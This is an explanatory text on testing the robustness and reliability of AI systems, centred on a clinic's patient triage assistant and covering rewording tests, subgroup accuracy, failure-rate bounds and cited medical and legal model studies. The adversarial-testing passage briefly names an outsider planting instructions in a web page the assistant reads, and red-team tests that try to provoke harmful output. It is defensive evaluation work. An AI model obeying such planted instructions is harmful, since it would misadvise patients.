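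Anyone who calls a system robust should say what may change, how far it may change and how much loss is tolerable. "The assistant is robust to spelling mistakes" specifies only what may change. A testable claim would be that with up to three spelling mistakes in a typed English message, accuracy falls by at most 1 percentage point and the advice changes for at most 2 percent of messages.

### ISO/IEC 24029 and Article 15

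Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and leaves all three choices open. The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards describes how to make them for neural networks, which include language models. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of the third part, on statistical tests, in December 2025. The draft defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system could do, but its procedure only requires the organisation to describe the domain in which it intends the system to work, choose the changes it will test, and normally set a threshold before testing. Like Article 15, the draft doesn't specify a number for the threshold, but if the organisation sets one in advance, an outsider can check the result against it.

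The draft separates changes inside the domain from changes outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. Users can learn from a test on Austrians what to expect if Austrians use the recogniser anyway, though the test doesn't make it suitable for them. For the patient assistant, spelling mistakes are inside the domain and a father's message about his baby is outside. A system can also be robust by detecting a change and handing control to a person, and the tester then measures how well it detects the change. The assistant would pass this test if it reliably handed the father over to a nurse.

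Robustness differs from three properties that people often mention alongside it:

- **Accuracy** is the share of right answers on one set of cases. An assistant that tells everyone to see a doctor today never changes its advice, however patients phrase their messages, and is useless. The Commission's request to the European standards bodies lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*.
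- **Reliability** is the probability of working without failure over a stated number of uses under stated conditions. Robustness concerns what happens to performance when those conditions change. (Another ISO standard classes robustness as a part of reliability.)
- **Security** is protection against people who attack the system. It overlaps with robustness when an attacker writes a misleading message. A stolen password that exposes patients' records is purely a security failure, and a typing mistake that changes the advice involves no attacker at all.

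### Rewording a case without changing the right answer

An invariance test uses pairs of cases that should get the same answer. The clinic takes past messages for which its doctors have agreed on the correct urgency. Someone rewrites each message with different words, spelling or order but the same facts. A doctor who has not seen the assistant's answers checks that the urgency is still the same. The clinic then gives both versions to the assistant and compares the advice for each pair.

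A doctor's check of reworded cases is easy to skip but important. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had a language model rewrite 60 medical cases in patients' language, with instructions to add and remove nothing. A physician found that eight of the rewrites (13 percent) had changed the urgency or the content. An assistant that changed its advice on one of these eight might have been right to do so.

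The test gives two measures. The drop from baseline is accuracy on the original messages minus accuracy on the reworded ones. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the advice differs. The same assistant can look very different on the two measures.

The clinic can't tell from the flip rate alone whether rewording made the assistant more or less accurate. Suppose the assistant is right on 920 of 1,000 original messages (92 percent) and changes its advice on 120 of them (12 percent) after rewording. If all 120 changes replaced right advice with wrong advice, accuracy would fall to 80 percent. If 80 of the changes corrected the 80 original mistakes and the other 40 introduced new ones, accuracy would rise to 96 percent.

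Now suppose accuracy on the reworded messages is 92 percent again, so the drop is zero. The number of patients who lose the right advice, x, must equal the number who gain it. The other 120 − 2x changes are from one wrong level to another. Only 80 messages had wrong advice to begin with, so

x + (120 − 2x) ≤ 80

which means that x is at least 40. It cannot exceed 60, because 2x cannot exceed 120. So between 40 and 60 patients in 1,000 would lose the right advice because of how they phrased their message, and only 86 to 88 percent would get the right advice with either wording. The developer could truthfully report 92 percent for both sets.

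*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four pathology models that answer questions about microscope slides. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on any model's accuracy, but it changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers. A change from one acceptable answer to another may do no harm, so the paper goes too far in calling such instability disqualifying in a clinic. Still, nobody could have found the unstable cases from the accuracy figures alone.

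The clinic therefore needs to know whether each flip spoils a right answer or corrects a wrong one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a separate rate for each, but comparing the two can mislead because they have different denominators. Suppose 920 patients first get the right advice and 80 get the wrong advice. If rewording then spoils the advice for 50 patients and corrects it for another 50, the rates are 50 out of 920, or 5 percent, and 50 out of 80, or 63 percent. Rewording looks beneficial, although the number of patients who get the right advice has not changed. For triage, the clinic should also count flips towards less urgent advice separately, because a change from "ambulance" to "rest at home" can kill someone.

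Some answers would change even if the patient sent the identical message twice. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 25 language models that grade other models' answers, compares how often each model agrees with itself after rewording and on an identical repeat. If 50 of the clinic's 1,000 messages get different advice on an identical repeat and 120 do after rewording, rewording accounts for roughly 70. In *JudgeSense*, the extra loss of agreement from rewording was largest on a task with an ordered scale, at 0.181, compared with 0.057 on the next worst task. Urgency levels also form an ordered scale, so the assistant may have the same weakness.

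### Wording, tone and answer format in recent models

The best evidence for the patient assistant comes from 60 triage cases. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote them for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested OpenAI's consumer health tool. After replacing the eight faulty rewrites, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording and the form of the answer.

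| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter from A to D, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's language | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Accuracy varied by less than six points across formats, but the share of emergencies rated too low was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. The last column is based on only four cases, covering asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Every free-text answer scored as a miss recommended seeing a doctor soon, typically the same day, and many also advised going to the emergency department if a measurement was high. Two language models then converted this advice into a single letter, so much of the apparent failure may come from the scoring.

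Requiring the model to answer with a letter isn't always better, however. On a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 letter answers. The patient assistant may ask up to ten questions before it shows one of four levels. None of these formats allowed questions, so the clinic has to test the format its patients will see.

The tone of a patient's message can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the gender of patients in medical cases or made their messages more colourful or more uncertain. Five models and a panel of doctors judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test. GPT-4o was right on 91.7 percent of the original cases, slightly more often than the doctors, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the messages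 were more colourful.

A colourful rewrite may also make the patient sound more ill, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority advice had stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of change, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and the doctors gained 0.8. The doctors' scores were stable partly because the researchers selected cases where their majority advice had not changed. That selection does not explain the models' losses, which are good evidence that tone alone can change a model's advice. However, all five models are now old.

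Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 dilemmas in which doctors could reasonably choose either of two treatments. For models such as GPT-5.2, rewording a dilemma changed decisions hardly more than repeating the same question did. Decisions did change when the researchers reversed what the patient wanted. These were carefully written cases with two options, so the result may not hold for a four-level scale and a half-finished message.

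Legal questions have produced much worse results. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models whether legal wording covered each of 138 scenarios, using nine versions of the question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once. This standard is strict, since one deviation in nine counts as inconsistency. A model that deviated at random on 10 percent of versions would be inconsistent on 61 percent of scenarios. Four of the versions, including ones with a negation or a request to disagree, produced 67 percent of the minority answers. A law firm could avoid some of this inconsistency by always using one plain version of the question, but it can't control how clients word their questions.

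Training can reduce sensitivity to wording. *RetiJev* (2026) describes a small model for eye disease that answered 99.6 percent of questions correctly when they were about standard notes and 83.0 percent when the notes were paraphrased. Adding one paraphrase of each training case raised accuracy on paraphrased notes to 99.5 percent. Accuracy was 97.4 percent when a different language model wrote the test paraphrases, so a developer who tests on the same kind of paraphrase used in training will overestimate the model's accuracy. The clinic can avoid this by asking a few patients or receptionists to write the test paraphrases.

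### Changes that should alter the answer

An assistant can pass every invariance test by ignoring what patients write, so the clinic also needs sensitivity tests, in which a small change to the message changes the right answer. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means something else, the share of ill people whom a test detects.) For example, a doctor writes "I've had a headache since yesterday, it came on slowly", then changes the ending to "it came on in seconds, the worst of my life". Only the second message suggests a possible bleed in the brain. The doctor records the right urgency for both versions, and the assistant passes only if it gets both right. If any change of advice counted as a success, an assistant could pass by giving less urgent advice for the second message, such as "rest at home" instead of "appointment next week".

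*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of six models, tested whether models change their answers when a medical image changes. The researchers took 40 multiple-choice questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option right, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, but a fall this large suggests that GPT-5 often failed to revise its answer when the image changed.

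In another of the study's tests, GPT-5 answered 37.7 percent of 175 questions correctly without the images that doctors considered necessary, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the benchmark to measure how well models read images. The study's claim that trivial changes make models flip their answers has weaker support. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7 to 32.0 percent without the image but rose from 66.3 to 70.9 percent with it. These figures measure overall accuracy, not how many individual answers flipped.

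*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* tested the same idea in pathology a year later. One of its four models, SlideChat, was just as accurate when the researchers removed the microscope slide or substituted another patient's. SlideChat's answers also changed the least when the questions were reworded, so a hospital that chose a model for that stability would have chosen one whose accuracy did not depend on the patient's slide.

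In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on 240 cases, first in clean form and then with noise, emotion or contradictions. Low flip rates in this study also need careful interpretation, because they count only correct judgments that the model later reversed. When patients contradicted their own test results, for example by denying that they drank, GPT-5 reversed 27 percent of its correct judgments and DeepSeek reversed 6 percent. When judging which problem was most urgent, both reversed 5 percent.

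A version of Qwen that its developers compressed to run on cheaper hardware reversed only 3 percent of its urgency judgments, but it extracted far less of the relevant information from noisy messages. Shen and colleagues describe its judgments as absent rather than stable. That description is too strong for urgency, because the model was right on 39 of 40 clean cases and kept nearly all of those answers. It would still be a poor choice for an assistant that has to explain its advice and pass a correct summary to a nurse.

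The most systematic version of the two kinds of test comes from law. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese criminal cases in which the model had to choose the applicable statutes. Changing the defendant's wealth should not affect the choice, while changing an intentional act to a negligent one may require a different statute. On changes that mattered, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer and 0.69 for choosing the right statutes. This gap illustrates why testers should check whether the new answer is correct as well as whether it changed. A system that added formal logical checks to GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 and 0.77 on the same measures.

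### New patients, languages and practices

Sometimes the whole mix of cases changes, rather than a single message. To prepare for this, the clinic chooses subgroups before testing, such as patients over 75 or those who write in Spanish, and reports the accuracy and number of cases for each. The lowest accuracy among the subgroups is the worst-group performance.

Suppose the assistant is right for 94 percent of English messages and 84 percent of Spanish ones. If 80 percent of patients write in English and the rest write in Spanish, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 84 = 92 percent. At a new branch where half the patients write in Spanish, overall accuracy falls to 89 percent. Worst-group accuracy, which here is the accuracy for patients who write in Spanish, is 84 percent in both places.

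This calculation assumes that Spanish speakers at the new branch write like those at the old one. In Spain, someone who is "constipado" has a cold, while in much of Latin America the word can mean constipated. The clinic can find such problems only with messages from the new population. Medical practice changes too. If a new drug that makes stomach pain more dangerous comes into wide use, the old test cases may contain wrong answers. A doctor has to review the cases before the clinic can use them to measure robustness.

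Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health shows how much an overall figure can hide. They ran each of their 60 cases in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care and remarks by relatives. On the half of the cases with a single right answer, the counts work out to about 66 percent accuracy overall:

| Right level of urgency | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35.2% |
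| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% |
| Emergency department now | 48.4% |

The emergency figure comes from 64 answers, all about the asthma and diabetes cases that Fraile Navarro and colleagues reused. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool made no such mistake in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke. The worst-group figure is therefore a good reason to test more emergencies, but it doesn't reliably show how many the tool would miss in general.

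The race comparison is uncertain for a similar reason. The tool gave advice that was not urgent enough to 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of white patients, and the data are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a serious one. Changing the race in an otherwise identical case also tests only how the label affects the tool's advice. It would miss any trouble the tool has with the way members of a group describe their symptoms.

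In one test case, a 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The tool displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results. Normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so the clinic should add irrelevant reassuring details to its own self-harm cases and check that the assistant still calls a crisis worker.

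### Inputs written to mislead

Adversarial testing checks whether someone can deliberately make the system fail. The clinic first writes down who might try this and why. A patient might exaggerate to get an earlier appointment, or an outsider might plant instructions in a web page that the assistant consults. The clinic then gives independent testers the access such a person would have and a fixed amount of time, and records how many attempts succeed. After fixing the weaknesses, it brings in testers with new ideas, because repeating the old attempts would show only whether the assistant resists those.

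The result is how often testers made the system fail with a stated amount of effort. It isn't the share of patients who will get bad advice, because ordinary patients don't search for the system's weak points. A real attacker may search for longer than the testers did.

Chen and colleagues also added manipulative framing and misleading legal references to their cases, none of which should have changed the applicable statutes. GPT-5.2 kept the same answer only 6 percent of the time, and the version with logical checks did so 26 percent of the time. The measure appears to count any change in the set of statutes, however minor. Even so, a law firm shouldn't use such a model to read the other side's submissions unless a lawyer checks its conclusions.

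Remarks can mislead a model without being malicious. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted 13.3 percent of the time when relatives or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3 percent when they did not. Thirty of the 32 shifts stayed within what doctors considered acceptable, so the wording had a clear effect but did little harm in the cases tested. The effect was not significant in cases where only one level of urgency was right.

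### Whether anyone can show robustness

It can be argued that nobody can ever show a system to be robust, because patients can write an unlimited number of messages, a test covers only a few thousand, and the next message may be the one that fails. Xian, Baker and colleagues accepted part of this argument in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025). They noted that understanding how every type of user interaction could cause a failure is costly or impractical, especially for someone who cannot inspect the model.

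The argument defeats the claim that a system works "under any circumstances", but not a claim limited to a stated range of inputs and a tolerated failure rate. Suppose the clinic says that at most 2 percent of its patients' typed English rewordings will change the advice. Unlike a claim that rewording never changes the advice, this one isn't refuted by a single change. The clinic can estimate the rate from a random sample of rewordings, without testing every possible one.

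Testing on a sample of messages has limits. Results from machine-written paraphrases support conclusions only about paraphrases of that kind, and a sample from this year is weak evidence about next year's patients. A low average failure rate is also weak protection against an attacker who searches for the messages that cause failures. Formal methods, the subject of the second part of the ISO/IEC series, can sometimes prove that no small change within a defined region alters the output. But similarity in spelling is a poor guide to similarity in meaning, since deleting "no" from "I have no chest pain" reverses what the patient is reporting.

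Xian and colleagues propose basing the range of tests on priority scenarios, the changes that people who know the work expect to matter most. For a chatbot about over-the-counter medicines, their list includes conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, drug interactions, paraphrases and typos, requests for prescription drugs, and questions about drugs that don't exist. Each item can become a few measurable tests. The right response to some items is to refuse, so the tests also cover the limits of the chatbot's job.

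They also surveyed what developers had tested in more than 50 biomedical models. They found no robustness tests for 31.4 percent of the models. The most common evidence, found for 33.3 percent, was similar performance on several datasets. This is weak support, because the datasets may hardly differ, or may differ in ways unrelated to a clinic's patients. Only 9.8 percent had results from an external site, and 5.9 percent had tests on deliberately shifted data. A downstream developer should therefore expect to do most of this testing itself.

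The proposal is sensible but untested. Xian and colleagues did not compare it with other ways of choosing tests. The clinic can extend its list from old calls and early failures, as it does with its hazard table. A first list might look like this:

| What changes | How far | Right result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and spelling | Rewrites by 20 patients, which a doctor has checked | Same level | Flips, with flips to less urgent advice counted separately |
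| One decisive symptom | One phrase, such as "came on in seconds" | The new correct level | Pairs with both answers right |
| Language and age | English and Spanish, three age bands | Equally good advice | Accuracy of the worst group |
| Irrelevant reassurance | A relative's opinion or a normal blood test | Same level, and the same call to a crisis worker | Emergencies and self-harm cases missed |
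| Attempts to obtain forbidden advice | Two testers for one week | Refusal or a nurse | Successful attempts |
| A message outside the service's limits | Children, pregnancy, other languages | A nurse takes over | Share of such messages detected |

ISO/IEC also require tests of meaningful combinations, which could easily matter more than any single change. For example, an elderly man may write in misspelt Spanish that his chest has felt tight since breakfast but his wife says it is nothing. The assistant might handle his age, spelling, language and wife's opinion correctly when each is tested alone, but still tell him to go back to bed when they occur together.

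## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

Suppose the patient assistant gives the right advice on all 300 cases in the clinic's test. It could still give the next patient bad advice, so the clinic can't claim that the assistant never fails. The clinic can calculate how high the failure rate might still be, and how many more cases it would need to test to support a lower figure.

Reliability, the probability of working without failure under stated conditions, falls as the number of uses grows. If the assistant fails in one conversation in 1,000 and failures are independent, its reliability is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent, over 100 conversations and about 37 percent over 1,000.

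To measure reliability, the clinic has to say what counts as a failure, fix the operating conditions and find out how often each kind of case comes up. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that nobody has settled these things for AI agents, meaning systems that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent that browses the web may meet any page and any instruction. The patient assistant has a narrower job. Its specification fixes the conditions, old call records show the mix of cases, and the clinic can define a failure as advice less urgent than its doctors agreed on. (Needless referrals need a separate count.)

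### From a clean test to an upper limit

Let p be the unknown probability of failure in one conversation. If the clinic draws n cases at random from the conversations it expects, and the outcomes are independent, the assistant passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 2 percent, it would pass 300 out of 300 cases only 0.2 percent of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, it would do so 74 percent of the time, so the same result is only weak evidence against that rate.

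The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is 0.99 percent after 300 passes, which supports a claim of "below 1 percent", and a claim of "below 0.1 percent" needs 3,000 passes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without one could still have a complication rate of 5 percent.

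The 95 percent in "95 percent limit" describes the method. If the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, a random sample of 300 cases would contain no failures less than 5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that this assistant's failure rate is below 1 percent, because that probability also depends on what the clinic had reason to believe before the test.

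Good systems often fail such a test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the claimed limit of 0.1 percent, has only a 22 percent chance of passing 3,000 cases without a failure. The clinic can instead run a larger test that allows some failures. About 4,750 cases with one failure, or 6,300 with two, support the same claim. The clinic must choose the number of cases and allowed failures in advance. If it runs 3,000 cases and extends the test to 4,750 only after seeing a failure, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent will pass nearly 8 percent of the time instead of 5.

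If the company repairs the failure and runs the same cases again, a pass would show only that the repair worked on those cases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software. The repaired assistant is a new version and needs to be tested on new cases.

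Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. One public test set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces harmful output, the odds that the model's failure rate on such prompts is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent rise by a factor of about 14. The factor is only 1.3 when the rates compared are 0.05 and 0.1 percent, and practically 1 when they are one in 200,000 and one in 100,000. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence about common failures, but it would be a mistake for a laboratory to cite it as evidence about catastrophic failures that may occur once in a million uses.

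### Cases that share a fate

The formula assumes independent tests. Suppose the clinic has 300 cases, writes ten versions of each and gets 3,000 correct answers. If the assistant handles one description of a heavy arm correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so they add less evidence than nine new cases would. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

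Here m is the number of versions of each case and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 tests count as about 545 independent tests. The upper limit rises from 0.1 to 0.55 percent.

The adjustment is approximate when a test finds no failures. The beta-binomial, a common model of clustered failures, gives about 880 effective tests instead of 545. The clinic can't estimate r from a clean result, since there are no failures to correlate, so it has to take the value from an earlier test or assume the worst case, r = 1, where the 3,000 tests count as 300. Rewordings still help find unstable advice, but a clinic that wants to support a lower failure rate should spend its money on new cases.

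Finance has the same problem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes accepting a document-reading system only if the upper limit on its error rate for critical fields, such as amounts and account numbers, meets a threshold fixed in advance. By the formula above, a bank needs 2,995 such fields read without an error to support an error rate below 0.1 percent. One long bank statement might contain hundreds of these fields, but pages from one document, or invoices from one supplier, are not necessarily independent. A system that misreads a minus sign in one layout may misread it on every page.

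### Failures that the grader misses

Somebody or something has to decide whether each answer was right. If a grader spots only 80 percent of failures, the rate of visible failures is 0.8p, and a clean result limits that rate to 3/n. So

p ≤ 3/(0.8n) = 3.75/n

The upper limit is a quarter higher than with a perfect grader, so the clinic needs about 3,750 clean tests instead of 3,000. If the tests are also clustered as in the earlier example, 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate of roughly 0.7 percent, seven times the figure the clinic might have advertised.

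The clinic can measure how often the grader catches wrong answers by adding some to the test that its doctors know are wrong. If the grader catches 80 of 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72 percent. A single rate can also hide a kind of failure that the grader nearly always misses. If the grader is a language model, it may accept "it's only heartburn" for the same reason the assistant said it, and running more tests won't correct that. The added answers should therefore include every dangerous failure in the clinic's hazard table.

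Answer keys contain mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 tasks. An error in the key can also cause a dangerous answer to be marked correct.

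### Emergencies need their own sample

If 20 of every 1,000 patients have an emergency, a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains about 60 emergencies. If the assistant gets all 3,000 right, the clinic can claim an overall failure rate below 0.1 percent. But it has tested only 60 emergencies, so the upper limit on the failure rate for emergencies is 4.9 percent, or almost one in 20.

To support the claim that the model misses fewer than 1 percent of emergencies, the clinic needs to test it on about 300 emergencies. A random sample would need about 15,000 conversations to include that many. It is much easier to take 300 emergencies from past records, test the model on them separately, and report one rate for emergencies and another for everybody else. Pooling the results would produce a misleading figure, because emergencies would make up a much larger share of the test than of the conversations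 the clinic normally handles.

Failure rates can also differ between kinds of emergency. In the test described earlier, ChatGPT Health handled stroke and other textbook emergencies without a mistake but often underrated the urgency of an asthma emergency. A test of 300 emergencies that included 250 heart attacks would provide little evidence about asthma. To support the 1 percent claim for each of ten kinds of emergency, the clinic would again need about 3,000 cases, and small clinics would probably have to pool their records to find that many.

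### The same case, eight times

A patient gets only one conversation, and the assistant's advice on the same case can vary from run to run. If an assistant succeeds in 95 percent of runs, and the runs are independent with the same success rate on every case, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability

0.95^8 = 0.66

This figure also depends on how failures are spread across cases. Another assistant might always succeed on 95 percent of cases and always fail on the other 5 percent. Its average is also 95 percent, but it gets eight successes in a row on 95 percent of cases. This assistant is much easier to make safe, because the clinic can find the cases it fails and pass them to a nurse. The clinic has to run each case several times to tell the two assistants apart, but the repeats don't count as new cases in the 3/n formula.

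Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Where the models allowed it, they turned off deliberate randomness. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

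(2q − 1)²

where q is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that approves a refund three times out of five on an identical request scores 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, a score that combines consistency with robustness and how well agents predict their own success, improved only a little over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Safety improved, with the most recent models breaking far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation.

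These results are good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring consistency, but they don't give a failure rate for any product. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, each benchmark used only one software setup, and stronger models have come out since. The consistency score can also mislead, because a model that gives the same wrong answer five times gets a perfect score. The clinic should report the share of cases the model got right on every run.

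### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

For civil airliners, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic argument that testing cannot demonstrate such low failure rates, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A single failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

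Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the need for impractically long testing, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and the rest rarely appear. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program's failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed its first six bugs. Assuming that this trend would continue, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

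Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the opposite direction, by asking what an observer may believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failure. For an observer who starts with no useful information, the probability that the system survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

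Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives an input only once a month and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, a test equivalent to their million-year example takes 16 days. The patient assistant is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because a company can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. A claim of one failure in a million conversations would need three million tests without a failure, which a computer could finish quickly. But if doctors need five minutes to agree on the right advice for each case, the answer key would take them 250,000 hours. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly observed that cheap simulation had made enormous tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader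 had become more important. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. How low a rate anyone can support depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather.

### Starting with a justified belief

One reply to the impossibility argument is that assessors already know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines a prior belief with test results, and the prior could supply what the tests can't, but the prior is hard to justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) develops a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits that statement.

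Suppose the clinic wants to show that the assistant fails less than once in 1,000 conversations, and has good reason to be 75 percent confident, before testing, that the rate is at most one in 10,000. The least favourable distribution puts the 75 percent exactly at one in 10,000 and the other 25 percent at one in 1,000. After n clean, independent tests, the clinic's confidence is

0.75 × 0.9999^n / (0.75 × 0.9999^n + 0.25 × 0.999^n)

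This reaches 95 percent confidence after about 2,050 tests, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary formula. If the clinic starts out only 50 percent confident, it needs about 3,270, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the number of tests needed.

Salako and Zhao also examine an assessor who suspects that the tests are not independent. As tests pass without a failure, her confidence rises at first but eventually falls, because a very long run without a failure suggests that the tests are too easy or that the grader overlooks failures. A few isolated failures can then leave her more confident than none would, because they are evidence against her suspicion that the outcomes all depend on one another. The decline doesn't occur for software simple enough to contain no faults, as some nuclear protection software might be, but no one can reasonably expect a language model to be free of faults.

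Confidence in an extremely low failure rate has to come almost entirely from the prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before testing that the system will achieve the million. A developer's good record doesn't justify such a belief. If all ten of its earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the probability that the eleventh will do so is 11/12, or 92 percent. A downstream developer has even weaker grounds for the belief, because a new model may differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody outside the supplier can see.

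### Adding a different safeguard

Engineers often protect against failure with redundant systems. Butler and Finelli give the example of three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion inputs. Under that assumption, engineers could test each program to support its individual failure rate, then calculate the combined rate by multiplication.

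Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

The patient assistant checks for emergencies with both a language model and a fixed set of questions. Suppose each misses one emergency in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same emergency one time in 10,000. But a confused patient who writes vaguely may also answer the fixed questions wrongly. If the questions miss 30 percent of the emergencies that the model misses, both fail in three emergencies out of 1,000, which is 30 times as often.

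Measuring this overlap separately doesn't reduce the number of emergencies the clinic needs. Suppose it collects 100 emergencies that the model missed, and the questions catch all 100. The questions then probably miss at most 3 percent of such cases, which puts the joint rate at no more than about 0.03 percent. But if the model misses one emergency in 100, finding 100 misses takes about 10,000 emergencies, and 10,000 emergencies without a joint failure would support the same limit directly. The clinic can't calculate the joint rate by multiplying the two miss rates, but the second safeguard still makes patients safer. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) reports clear evidence that different versions together can be expected to be more reliable than one.

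A skilled attempt to break the system can be more informative than a random test. Kaur imagines a team of testers that would provoke the harmful behaviour 90 percent of the time from an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time from a safe one. If the team tries once and fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no failure in a passive test meant to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. The attempt would provide no evidence if the team broke safe and unsafe models equally often. Kaur's numbers are invented, so somebody has to measure the rates for a real team, for instance by planting faults in copies of the assistant and counting how many the testers find.

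### Learning from use

Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone exchanges that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year before a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for this came from many exchanges that had been running for a long time.

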